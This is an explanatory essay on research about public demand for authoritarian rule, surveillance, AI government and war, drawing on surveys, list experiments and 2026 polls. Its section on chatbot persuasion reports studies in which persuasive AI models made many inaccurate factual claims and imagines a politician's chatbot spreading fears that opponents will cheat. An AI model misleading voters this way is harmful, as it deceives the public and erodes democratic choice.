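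Populist parties' vote share rose by just under half a point a year, which adds up to nearly ten points over two decades and can turn a fringe party into a partner in government. Bartels's more important claim is that public opinion did not drive the rise. He points out that the Swiss People's Party regularly wins 25–30% of the vote in a country with unusually high trust in politicians. Populist parties were slow to emerge in Belgium, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, where populist attitudes were more common. He thinks their success depends more on their leaders, their rivals and the electoral system than on public opinion.

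Bartels accepts that a minority feels more strongly about immigration than before. Such a minority could raise a party's vote without changing average opinion much. But it would still be a minority, and its views on immigration would not mean that it wanted a dictatorship.

His account of Hungary is more persuasive. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won in 2010 because scandals and mismanagement had discredited the governing Socialists. Support for Fidesz was then unrelated to anti-immigrant feeling or distrust of politicians. The party won 53% of the vote but two-thirds of the seats, and Orbán used that majority to change the electoral system and restrict the media. In Poland, the Law and Justice party campaigned in 2015 on child benefits and tax breaks, and filled the courts with loyalists after it won. It lost power in 2023 with 35% of the vote, only slightly less than the 38% it had won in 2015.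 The main change was that the opposition parties agreed to govern together.

Leaders can also change what their supporters think. In 2014, 10% of Republicans had a favourable view of Vladimir Putin. By December 2016, after more than a year of Donald Trump praising him, 37% did.

In *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Thomas Carothers and Brendan Hartnett checked whether the pattern holds beyond Europe. They examined the elections that brought to power leaders who later weakened democracy in 12 countries, including Brazil, India, Turkey and the United States. Only three of the winners had campaigned on specific promises of antidemocratic action: Trump and Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines in 2016, and Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil in 2018. All three also made many other promises. Some of the other winners looked like the more democratic choice. Tunisia's Kais Saied, for example,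 was a constitutional scholar running against a man with close ties to the old dictatorship.

Carothers and Hartnett also found little sign that poverty had turned voters against democracy. In the five years before these elections, inequality fell in eight of the 12 countries and poverty fell in nine.

Support for these leaders after they took office is harder to interpret. Nayib Bukele of El Salvador won re-election in 2024 with almost 85% of the vote, and Duterte and India's Narendra Modi also stayed popular. Carothers and Hartnett think many of their supporters put up with the damage to democracy because they liked the policies, and that some probably welcomed it as justified. But popularity is weaker evidence of what voters want when the leader controls the media. Before Turkey's 2023 elections, a state television channel gave Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's campaign 32 hours of coverage and his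 main rival 32 minutes.

Trump, Bolsonaro and Poland's Law and Justice party all lost re-election. Their antidemocratic actions hardly bothered their core supporters, but drove away some less committed voters and helped mobilise their opponents. Trump won again in 2024, after trying to overturn his 2020 defeat.

Bartels seems right about how these leaders first reach power, because voters can't knowingly choose something nobody has offered them. Svolik's explanation better fits later elections, when voters have seen what the leader does. They largely agree on the facts, and Bartels himself cites Graham and Svolik's experiment, but they disagree about who is responsible. Bartels thinks citizens have always cared more about their own lives than about democratic procedure, so he blames the politicians who exploit this. Svolik and colleagues reply that every democracy will produce some politicians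 with authoritarian ambitions, and that these politicians succeed only if voters let them.

### Fear that the other side will cheat first

Voters may also support a violation because they think it will protect them. Suppose a voter values the possible outcomes like this:

| | The other side keeps the rules | The other side breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| My side keeps the rules | 3 | 0 |
| My side breaks them | 2 | 1 |

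This voter's favourite outcome is for everyone to keep the rules. If *p* is the chance that the other side will keep them, keeping the rules is worth 3*p* on average and breaking them is worth *p* + 1, so keeping them is better only if *p* is above 50%. A voter who sincerely prefers democracy will therefore support breaking the rules once convinced that the other side will probably break them.

The same kind of fear can lead a government into a preventive war. Braley and colleagues compare this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so correcting a false belief wouldn't change how either one plays. Their results fit the table above better.

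Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023) surveyed 1,973 Americans for *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*. The more Democrats and Republicans believed the other party's supporters were willing to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves. Both sides greatly overestimated the other's willingness.

The researchers then tried to correct the mistake in two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people. They asked participants seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy, and after each answer told them what the other side's supporters had really said. Participants became more committed to democratic norms and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. In a Stanford University competition with 32,059 participants, the method reduced antidemocratic attitudes more than any of the other 24 finalists.

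These results show what people say in surveys, and the correction covers only ordinary voters. People could learn that most of the other party's voters support fair elections and still distrust its politicians. Fear also does not explain every case. Before the 2020 election, researchers questioned Trump supporters who wanted him to resist a defeat. According to Carothers and Hartnett, their main reason was that they liked Trump and disliked Joe Biden, not that they worried about the election's integrity.

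Politicians can create this fear by accusing their opponents of planning to steal an election. If most of the fear comes from such accusations, Braley and colleagues' explanation supports Bartels, because politicians still start the damage.

### What would count as real demand

According to Svolik, people who really wanted authoritarian rule would reward a candidate for an undemocratic act, all else being equal. No group in the seven European countries did this on average, though a few people within a group could have.

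If voters were asking for authoritarian rule, Bartels argues, the public would turn against courts or elections before prominent politicians did, and would choose candidates who openly promised to dismantle those institutions. Of the 12 cases, Duterte's victory comes closest to this pattern. As mayor of Davao City, he had ordered killings of suspected criminals, and he promised to extend his methods to the whole country. He also threatened to disband or ignore Congress if it got in his way. But many Filipinos may have voted for him mainly because he had persuaded them that crime was out of control.

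If Braley and colleagues are right, we can test why people support violations of democratic norms by seeing whether they still do after learning that their opponents don't plan any. Those who change their minds wanted protection from those opponents.

An ambitious leader may not need voters to want authoritarian rule by any of these standards. In a safe district or a polarised country, it is often enough that supporters dislike the alternative more.

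### Could AI create the demand?

If chatbots can change people's political views, they might persuade voters to want a dictator, or at least to tolerate one. Two large experiments published in 2025 tested how persuasive chatbots are on ordinary political questions.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with an AI model. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that combining the best model, training and instructions would raise this to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

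A month after people talked to GPT-4o, only 36–42% of the original effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which counts against the fear that AI will find each person's psychological weakness. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive setup were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. With extra training, even a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

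Before the 2024 election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Trump or Kamala Harris. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about two or three points out of 100, and roughly a third of that gain remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The effect was stronger on people who had opposed the candidate. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

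Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. Comparing the chatbots' effect with that figure makes them look more persuasive than they are, because their effect was measured in points on a preference scale rather than in votes. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 in favour of Harris would still vote for Trump. The participants had also agreed to take part and knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, whereas most voters would probably close the chat window.

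In the interview with Truex, Jennifer Pan is unsure whether AI will affect turnout or votes at all, because all the candidates and parties can use it to compete for voters' attention. Suppose a party's chatbot moves people by three points, but only one voter in ten talks to it long enough to be persuaded. The average shift is 0.3 points, and it disappears if the other party's chatbot does equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues also name attention as perhaps the most important limit on their results.

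Neither experiment tested whether AI can make people want authoritarian rule. Persuading someone to give up elections may be much harder than changing their mind about a tax. But a politician's chatbot could, without mentioning elections, make the other party's policies sound unbearable, which in Graham and Svolik's model makes voters more forgiving of their own side. Or it could tell voters that their opponents were planning to cheat. David Rand, a senior author of both experiments, says in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that runs out of accurate evidence starts "making up claims". The same technology could also deliver Braley and colleagues' seven corrections to millions of people at little cost.

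Pan's objection is weakest where one side controls the tools. If Turkey's government controlled the country's main chatbots as it controls state television, the opposition's AI might reach too few people to cancel out their effect. Such chatbots could produce high approval for a ruler, and perhaps sincere belief. To find out whether people really wanted that ruler, researchers would have to see whether the support lasted once people could easily hear the other side.

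## Whether people want surveillance and government by AI

Most Chinese people who answer surveys say they approve of digital surveillance. The best-known example is the social credit system, which the government announced in 2014 as a way to make people and companies more trustworthy. By 2018 it was still a patchwork of schemes run by companies and trials in 43 cities. The city trials rewarded some residents and blacklisted others, mostly by sharing records, with little use of advanced algorithms. A blacklisted person might be unable to buy a train ticket or get a loan.

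### Why people say yes

Genia Kostka, a political scientist in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in early 2018 and found that 80% approved of social credit, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved (*China's social credit systems are highly popular*, MERICS). But most of them knew social credit as a service they had chosen. More than 80% used a commercial scheme, usually Sesame Credit, and a good score could let them rent things without a deposit or check in faster at a hotel. Of those living in a city with a government scheme, only 11% knew they were part of it.

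Respondents also hoped that social credit would protect them from fraud and unsafe food, and 72% said a company's rating had influenced what they bought. Kostka adds in *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, that three-quarters thought Chinese society had a trust problem that social credit could help to solve. Few worried that the government would misuse their data, and most assumed the intelligence services could see it anyway. People who think they have already lost their privacy don't expect to lose more by approving of social credit, so their approval is weak evidence that they want to be watched.

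Wealthy and educated people were the most enthusiastic about China's social credit system. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* reports that Communist Party members were less likely than others to support it, perhaps because they resented the extra scrutiny.

Facial recognition is closer to the AI surveillance that worries Amodei. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed 6,633 people in four countries in 2019. These are the answers of the 92% who had heard of the technology:

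| | China | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
| Oppose it in general | 9% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Accept its use by government | 51% | 38% | 42% | 37% |
| Support government surveillance in general | 52% | 40% | 47% | 38% |

In all four countries, people were more likely to accept facial recognition if they thought it improved security or efficiency, and less likely if they expected it to violate privacy or increase discrimination. Even in China, only about half accepted its use by government.

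The sample probably liked technology more than the general public does, because the researchers recruited people through phone apps that offered rewards such as vouchers and extra features. Some respondents also misunderstood the question. A fifth of the Germans said they had seen facial recognition in streets or stations, but only one station in Berlin had tried it, so they had probably seen ordinary cameras.

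### What happens when people learn about repression

Public approval of a surveillance system may depend on people not knowing what else it can do. By 2018 at least ten Chinese local governments had rules for using social credit to punish petitioners and protesters, but people who relied on state media were unlikely to know this. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao examined 646 state media reports on the system. Only 2.8% were at all negative, and only one sentence in one report concerned possible political repression.

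SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* describes a 2019 experiment with 750 students at three leading Chinese universities. Some students read about social credit being used to punish a drunk driver who had caused an accident, some read about its use against a citizen who had criticised the government, some read about both, and a fourth group read about neither. Average support for social credit was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repressive use lowered support by 12%, or about 0.9 points, and the drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media. Reading about the drunk driver did not raise support.

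Ignorance of the repression explains some of the support but not most of it, because the students who learned about it still rated the system well above the middle of the scale. Some may have thought that punishing a few critics was acceptable if it kept order, and others may have been afraid to give a lower score.

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran a larger experiment with 2,133 Chinese internet users in 2023. Everyone read that surveillance helps to catch criminals and control epidemics. Some also read that the state used it to monitor everyone's daily activities, that it used it to suppress dissent, or both. The examples of repression included health codes that stopped people from withdrawing their money, as in Henan. Participants then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), so an average below 2.5 means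 more opposition than support:

| Kind of surveillance | Average rating | Fall after reading about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.3 | 5% |
| Tracking the location of phones | about 2.7 | 12% |
| Analysing messages, searches and purchases on phones | about 2.2 | 13% |

Language models improve the last kind most, and it was unpopular on average. This opposition is more believable than the approval of cameras, because frightened people would have hidden it. However, most participants were under 40, and older people may feel differently. Chen and Zhan also measured only what people said, so their results do not show that anyone would resist.

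### Is the approval sincere?

Fear can inflate a dictator's approval ratings. List experiments can test for this by asking people only how many items on a list they agree with. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015. In January, one random group saw the names of three politicians and supported 1.11 of them on average. Another group saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin and supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% of Russians supported Putin. When asked directly, 86% said they did, so most of his support seemed genuine.

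The list does not protect people who see Putin's name and support nobody on it, because their truthful answer, "none", reveals that they don't support him. If everyone who answered "one" was hiding that they supported nobody, estimated support for Putin would drop to about 45%. Frye and colleagues think it implausible that most of them were.

List experiments in China found a much larger gap. In two online surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people, researchers asked about the government directly and then through lists:

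| Statement | Agreed when asked directly (June) | Estimate from lists |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% |
| I would not protest, because I am afraid | about 5% | nearly 40% |

These figures seem to show that about a quarter of Chinese people only pretend to support their government. But later work in Russia casts doubt on this. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, repeated their experiment several times between 2020 and 2022, and the gap for Putin had grown to between 9 and 23 points in most versions. They also tested Fidel Castro, Cuba's late leader, whom Russians can safely criticise. Fear should not affect answers about him, but his support also fell. The results for June 2022 were:

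| | Asked directly | Estimate from a list of politicians | Estimate from a list of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | 84% | 63% | 55% |
| Castro | 54% | 40% | 23% |

This is probably because people count less carefully as a list gets longer and miss some items they agree with. If this undercounting affected both men equally, fear could explain a gap of only seven points with the list of politicians and none with the list of statements. Both estimates are uncertain by ten points or more. Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some false answers.

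The Chinese surveys used lists of statements, a method that understated support for Castro by 31 points. An error that large could explain nearly all of the apparent fall in support for Xi. The error may have been smaller in China, where people answered online instead of in front of an interviewer.

Undercounting cannot explain why the share citing fear rose, however, because it makes every answer look rarer. Random answers could explain a rise, since they pull every estimate towards 50%, but more than three-quarters of respondents would have had to answer at random to turn 5% into 40%. Part of the rise may come from the direct question, which made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies as their reason for not protesting, while the list allowed both. Even so, fear probably keeps many Chinese people from protesting, although nobody knows how much it inflates approval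 of Xi.

None of these lists covered surveillance. If Kostka's respondents overstated their approval of social credit by as much as the Chinese lists suggest people overstate their approval of the government, about half would still have sincerely approved of it.

Sincere approval can also depend on what people believe others think. *Endogenous Popularity* (2024) reports experiments in Russia in which telling people about Putin's popularity changed their own support for him. A government that publishes inflated approval figures, or has AI accounts praise its surveillance cameras, might create some real approval.

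### Do young Americans want AI to make the laws?

The Blaze's *Shock poll* reports that almost half of the young Americans in one survey wanted an advanced AI system to create society's laws. Chris Talgo, who wrote the article, is editorial director of the Heartland Institute, the free-market think tank that sponsored the survey.

The actual figure was 41% in a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025). More people, 49%, were opposed, including 34% who were strongly opposed.

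The question encouraged people to agree. It began with the claims that AI had made significant advances and that many Americans were unhappy with their politicians, then asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", people would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an AI system control most public policy. It did not specify who would control the AI, whether voters could overrule it or what would happen to elections. Someone could agree because they imagined a fair and competent AI system that does not exist.

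In two other questions with similar introductions, 36% supported letting AI determine people's rights and 35% supported giving it control of the world's largest armed forces. The armed forces question said the purpose would be to reduce deaths in war. In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), Heartland's Donald Kendal described the results as an "AI strong man mentality". As with the strong-leader question, people may have been agreeing with the attractive part of the question.

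The sample is another problem. Rasmussen Reports combines automated calls to randomly selected phone numbers with an online panel for people who no longer have landlines, so most of these young respondents probably came from the panel. Some answers look careless. In its breakdown, 24% of those who strongly approved of Donald Trump said they had voted for Kamala Harris a year earlier. Some may have changed their minds, but probably not that many. Support for AI lawmakers was 59% among Hispanic respondents and 33% among white ones. The difference could be real, or it could reflect fake answers, since people who fake survey answers often claim to be Hispanic.

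If 20% of respondents were bogus and 90% of those agreed, the same invented rates as in the earlier example, real support would be about 29%, so careless answers could explain much of the result but not all of it.

### AI as an adviser or as a ruler

In 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that promotes public participation in decisions about AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their community to make decisions. Half wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided for themselves, 4% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8% wanted another person to do so.

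In the same survey, 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. This is close to the 41% in the Rasmussen poll, but it may reflect respondents' opinion of politicians more than a wish to be governed by AI. 66% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it makes more accurate decisions than people.

About a third did not rule it out. Some of them may want AI to govern, while others may be unsure or accept it only in certain cases. The participants came from an online panel, and 67% were under 35, so these percentages do not represent the world's population. Their answers still show that support depends heavily on what people are offered. An AI adviser can make politics easier to follow without taking away anyone's vote, and 77% said a personal AI report on what a local decision would mean for their household would encourage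 them to take part.

Random samples of Americans show a similar distinction. In a Pew survey of about 5,000 adults in June 2025, around six in ten said AI should play no role in deciding how to govern the country, but around seven in ten would let it play at least a small role in searching for financial crime. In an earlier Pew survey, from August 2024, 58% were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21% that it would go too far in regulating it.

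Many people also want limits on AI surveillance. Kostka and colleagues cite a 2019 poll in which 49% of British adults supported police use of facial recognition with appropriate safeguards, but 61% opposed its use on public transport. In an American survey by Pew that year, 56% trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, but the share was 43% among Black respondents and about 60% among white respondents. These figures are seven years old, and opinion may have changed as the technology spread.

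The evidence mostly shows that people want safety, convenience and better government. In both Chinese experiments, people liked surveillance less after learning that the authorities used it against critics, which suggests that they did not want the authorities to have unchecked power. Many still approved of it, however. Cameras that people accept for catching thieves can also identify protesters, so a government may get public support for the equipment without ever asking whether people accept that use.

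## Whether the public wants war

A government can start a war without public support and often gains that support soon afterwards. After al-Qaeda attacked the United States in September 2001, President George W. Bush's approval rose 39 points to 90%. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) gives this as an example of the rally effect, a short, sharp rise in a leader's approval during a crisis. That November, 92% of Americans approved of military action in Afghanistan (Morris, *Trump starts a war with Iran that few Americans support*).

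Iraq is better evidence that a public can want a war, because Iraq had not attacked the United States. In Gallup's polls in early 2003, before the invasion began, more than half of Americans favoured it. Support then rose, and 71% backed the decision in a late March Pew poll that Morris cites. The government had spent months wrongly claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but that campaign did not create the majority, because Gallup had already found about 52% in favour of an invasion in February 2001 and 61% in June 2002.

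People in dictatorships can support wars too. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub surveyed Russians online in April 2022, about two months after the invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 68% said they supported the war. Support was 53% in a list experiment, which hides each person's answer. List experiments tend to underestimate support, so a majority probably did support the war. State television gave Russians only the government's side.

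### Americans who would accept a nuclear strike

Survey experiments suggest that many Americans would support a nuclear attack if it were more likely to work than a conventional one. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a mock news story about al-Qaeda building a nuclear bomb in a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90% chance of working, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear attack. When the conventional attack's chance fell to 45%, about 51% did.

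Sagan and Valentino went further in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which described a war that Iran had started. The United States could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 of its soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred one that would kill two million. According to Stanford's security centre, CISAC, 67% preferred a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, so making the attack nuclear reduced support by only about 11 points.

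Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the strike. About 60% would have approved of the strike that killed two million, 12 points more than the share who preferred it. So at least 12% would have backed a decision they would not have made themselves.

Public support for using nuclear weapons extends beyond the United States. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in four countries for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French were about as willing as Americans, and the British were less so. Support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose. Schwartz (2024) ran experiments in the United States and India that varied which country used nuclear weapons. He writes in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of participants supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, though none of the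 targets could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 Americans versions of the Iran story that differed in how many American soldiers would die if the ground war continued. With 40,000 expected deaths, 50% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. With 100 expected deaths, more than 20% still did. When the story mentioned political opposition to the war but no military deaths, support fell to 14%.

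About 70% of all answers favoured continuing the ground war. Even with 40,000 American lives at stake, twice as many as in the 2017 study, support for the smaller strike was below 56%. Americans may have become more cautious, but Slovic and colleagues used an opt-in panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the two samples are not directly comparable.

People's answers also depended on which options they were offered. Among those who first considered only the strike that would kill two million, 28% chose it over the ground war. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for a nuclear attack rose to 40%. One person called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". An adviser who wanted a president to use a nuclear weapon could exploit this by also presenting a worse option.

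A minority seems to want revenge. Slovic and colleagues counted how many of eight punitive or conservative views each person held, such as support for the death penalty or for "a mighty leader" who would destroy sinfulness. People who held at least five were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none.

However, none of these experiments measures whether people want to start a war. In the Iran story, Iran attacks first, the ground war is already under way, and neither option in the main choice ends it peacefully. People were choosing how to fight, and many of those who chose the bomb said they wanted to protect American soldiers.

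### Deaths, prospects of success and the kind of enemy

If people care so much about their own soldiers, casualties should also make wars unpopular. The political scientist John Mueller compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars and found that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. Support would therefore fall as much when casualties rose from 100 to 1,000 as when they rose from 10,000 to 100,000. Casualties mounted as the wars went on, so some of the fall may have come from disappointment at how long the wars were lasting.

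Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found in *Success Matters* (2005) that Americans who expected the United States to win in Iraq were much more willing to accept further deaths. Adam Berinsky is more doubtful that the public weighs a war's losses at all. In an experiment he reports in *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007), telling Americans the true number of their soldiers killed in Iraq hardly changed their views. He argues that most people follow the politicians they trust, so the public divides over a war when party leaders disagree about it.

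Public support for an attack also depends on the enemy's form of government. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described a country developing nuclear weapons and asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would support bombing its nuclear sites. Support was about 11 points lower in the United States and 13 points lower in Britain when the country was a democracy rather than an otherwise identical autocracy. People saw the democracy as less threatening and thought attacking it was more immoral. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Mark Bell and Kai Quek found the same reluctance in China.

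Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy, in *Separate but Unequal*, suspect that the word "democracy" makes Americans picture a mostly white country, and that this explains much of their reluctance to attack democracies. If the reluctance does come from democracy itself, a country's drift toward authoritarian rule would not only harm its own citizens but also make foreign publics more willing to attack it.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

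The United States used force against two governments in early 2026, and pollsters asked about both before and after. The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela took place on 3 January. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a full-scale air war against Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The table uses polls by YouGov (2026) on overthrowing Maduro by force and on attacking Iran:

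| | Venezuela, December | Venezuela, 9–12 January | Iran, 20–23 February | Iran, just after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans in favour | 21% | 40% | 27% | 37% |
| Republicans in favour | 43% | 78% | 58% | 76% |

The first Iran question was about supporting an attack, while the one in YouGov's *How Americans feel about the US attack on Iran* was about approving of the attack that had happened. Opposition among Democrats barely changed, from 76% beforehand, according to YouGov, to 78% afterwards.

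Support for overthrowing Maduro almost doubled after the raid, but the new supporters had not asked for it beforehand. Some may have approved because it worked, and others seem to have followed their party. Before the raid, 58% of Republicans said Donald Trump should ask Congress before using force in Venezuela. A little over a week after it, only 21% said he should have. Views on foreign policy more broadly also changed. In two weeks while the raid was in the news, YouGov found that the share of Republicans who wanted the United States to take an active part in world affairs rose from 45% to 55%, while the share of Democrats fell from 58% to 47%. Little in the world had changed in that time, but a Republican president had just used force abroad.

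Trump had less success with Iran. Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed polls from the first two months of the war and found no rally that produced majority support. The best result for the government was an even split in a Fox News poll at the start. In Quinnipiac's polls, support fell from 40% of voters in early March to 30% in late July. This fits Berinsky's explanation, since most Democrats opposed the war from the beginning. It also fits that of Gelpi and colleagues, since 56% of Americans said within the first two days that they expected a long conflict.

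Republicans were also less committed to the war than their approval suggests. In April, 54% wanted a deal to end it as quickly as possible.

The poll questions that Ramsay and Gallagher describe are about such things as ground troops, petrol prices and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, so they cannot show whether AI affected anyone's view of the war. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked about AI-assisted targeting in May. It told people that the military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, half of them in the first 24 hours. More people supported this than opposed it, although the same respondents had been more sceptical about AI in war in general.

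### Would people mind less if machines did the fighting?

Machines could make war more acceptable by reducing the number of soldiers who die. If Mueller's rule still held and machines prevented nine in ten casualties, public support for a war would be about 15 percentage points higher at the same stage. Preventing half of them would add only four or five points.

Experiments support the idea that people are more willing to back an attack when it puts fewer of their own soldiers at risk. In experiments for *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found Americans more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. But air strikes by piloted aircraft also put fewer soldiers at risk than an invasion, so drones may add less to public support when they replace those strikes. Deaths on the other side also matter. Sarah Kreps found in *Flying Under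 the Radar* (2014) that Americans became less supportive of drone strikes when the question raised doubts about whether the strikes complied with international law, including the protection of civilians.

The Iran war suggests that keeping soldiers out of danger is not enough to win public support for a war. The United States fought it mainly from the air and sea, and most Americans still opposed it. Many doubted that it was necessary, and replacing soldiers with robots would not have addressed that objection.

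Although AI could make the public more willing to accept a small war, it might also reduce support for using nuclear weapons. In the experiment by Slovic and colleagues, people became much more willing to use a nuclear weapon as the expected number of American deaths rose. If robots did most of the fighting on the ground, a nuclear strike would save fewer soldiers.

Most people dislike the idea of weapons that choose their own targets. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries published in 2021, 61% opposed their use in war and 21% supported it. In February 2026, 49% of Americans wanted to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and only 21% favoured deployment, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The following month, the *AI Military Use Survey* (2026) by ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, found that 66%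 wanted safeguards against AI being used for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The question combined the two uses, so some people may have been thinking mainly of surveillance.

This opposition to autonomous weapons depends heavily on context. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz pointed out that earlier polls had asked about the weapons without providing any. When he provided context in two experiments, Americans became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American soldiers.

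A government that wanted such weapons would probably make these two arguments, so the 61% may not be much of an obstacle. People in the Slingshot poll were also more favourable once they heard about a specific military use. But a government's opponents can change the comparison too. Horowitz's respondents might have reacted differently to a story about an autonomous weapon that had killed a bus full of children.

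### Approving, paying, voting and not resisting

The public sometimes approves of war, but its approval usually depends on events. Only 27% of Americans supported attacking Iran a week before the United States did so, and most of those who approved afterwards were Republicans. If wanting war means supporting it in advance, polls show that a minority of Americans wanted war with Venezuela or Iran, while a majority wanted to invade Iraq.

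Far fewer people are willing to accept the hardships of war. In mid-March, 66% of Americans wanted to end their country's involvement in Iran quickly, even without achieving all its goals, while 27% wanted to continue until it had achieved them. Only 12% favoured sending ground troops. AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) found that by July, 64% thought the war had not been worth fighting, and most people said petrol prices were causing them stress. Petrol prices do not explain all the opposition, since most Americans had disapproved of the war from its first days.

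Elections gave voters little chance to choose this war. On the night he won the 2024 election, Trump promised to stop wars and not start them. Ramsay and Gallagher thought in August 2026 that anger over Iran was helping Democratic candidates for Congress, but voters who opposed the war had no clear alternative. In an April poll, 36% trusted Trump and the Republicans more on Iran, 33% the Democrats, and 24% neither.

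A lack of resistance is even weaker evidence that the public wants a war. The war continued into the summer although 60% of voters opposed it, and the United States had no draft to force people to either fight or refuse. Many Russians left their country to avoid the call-up of September 2022, months after most people surveyed had said they supported the war in Ukraine. A government with an army of machines would not need to call anyone up, so people who approved of a war in a poll might never have to decide whether they would fight in it.
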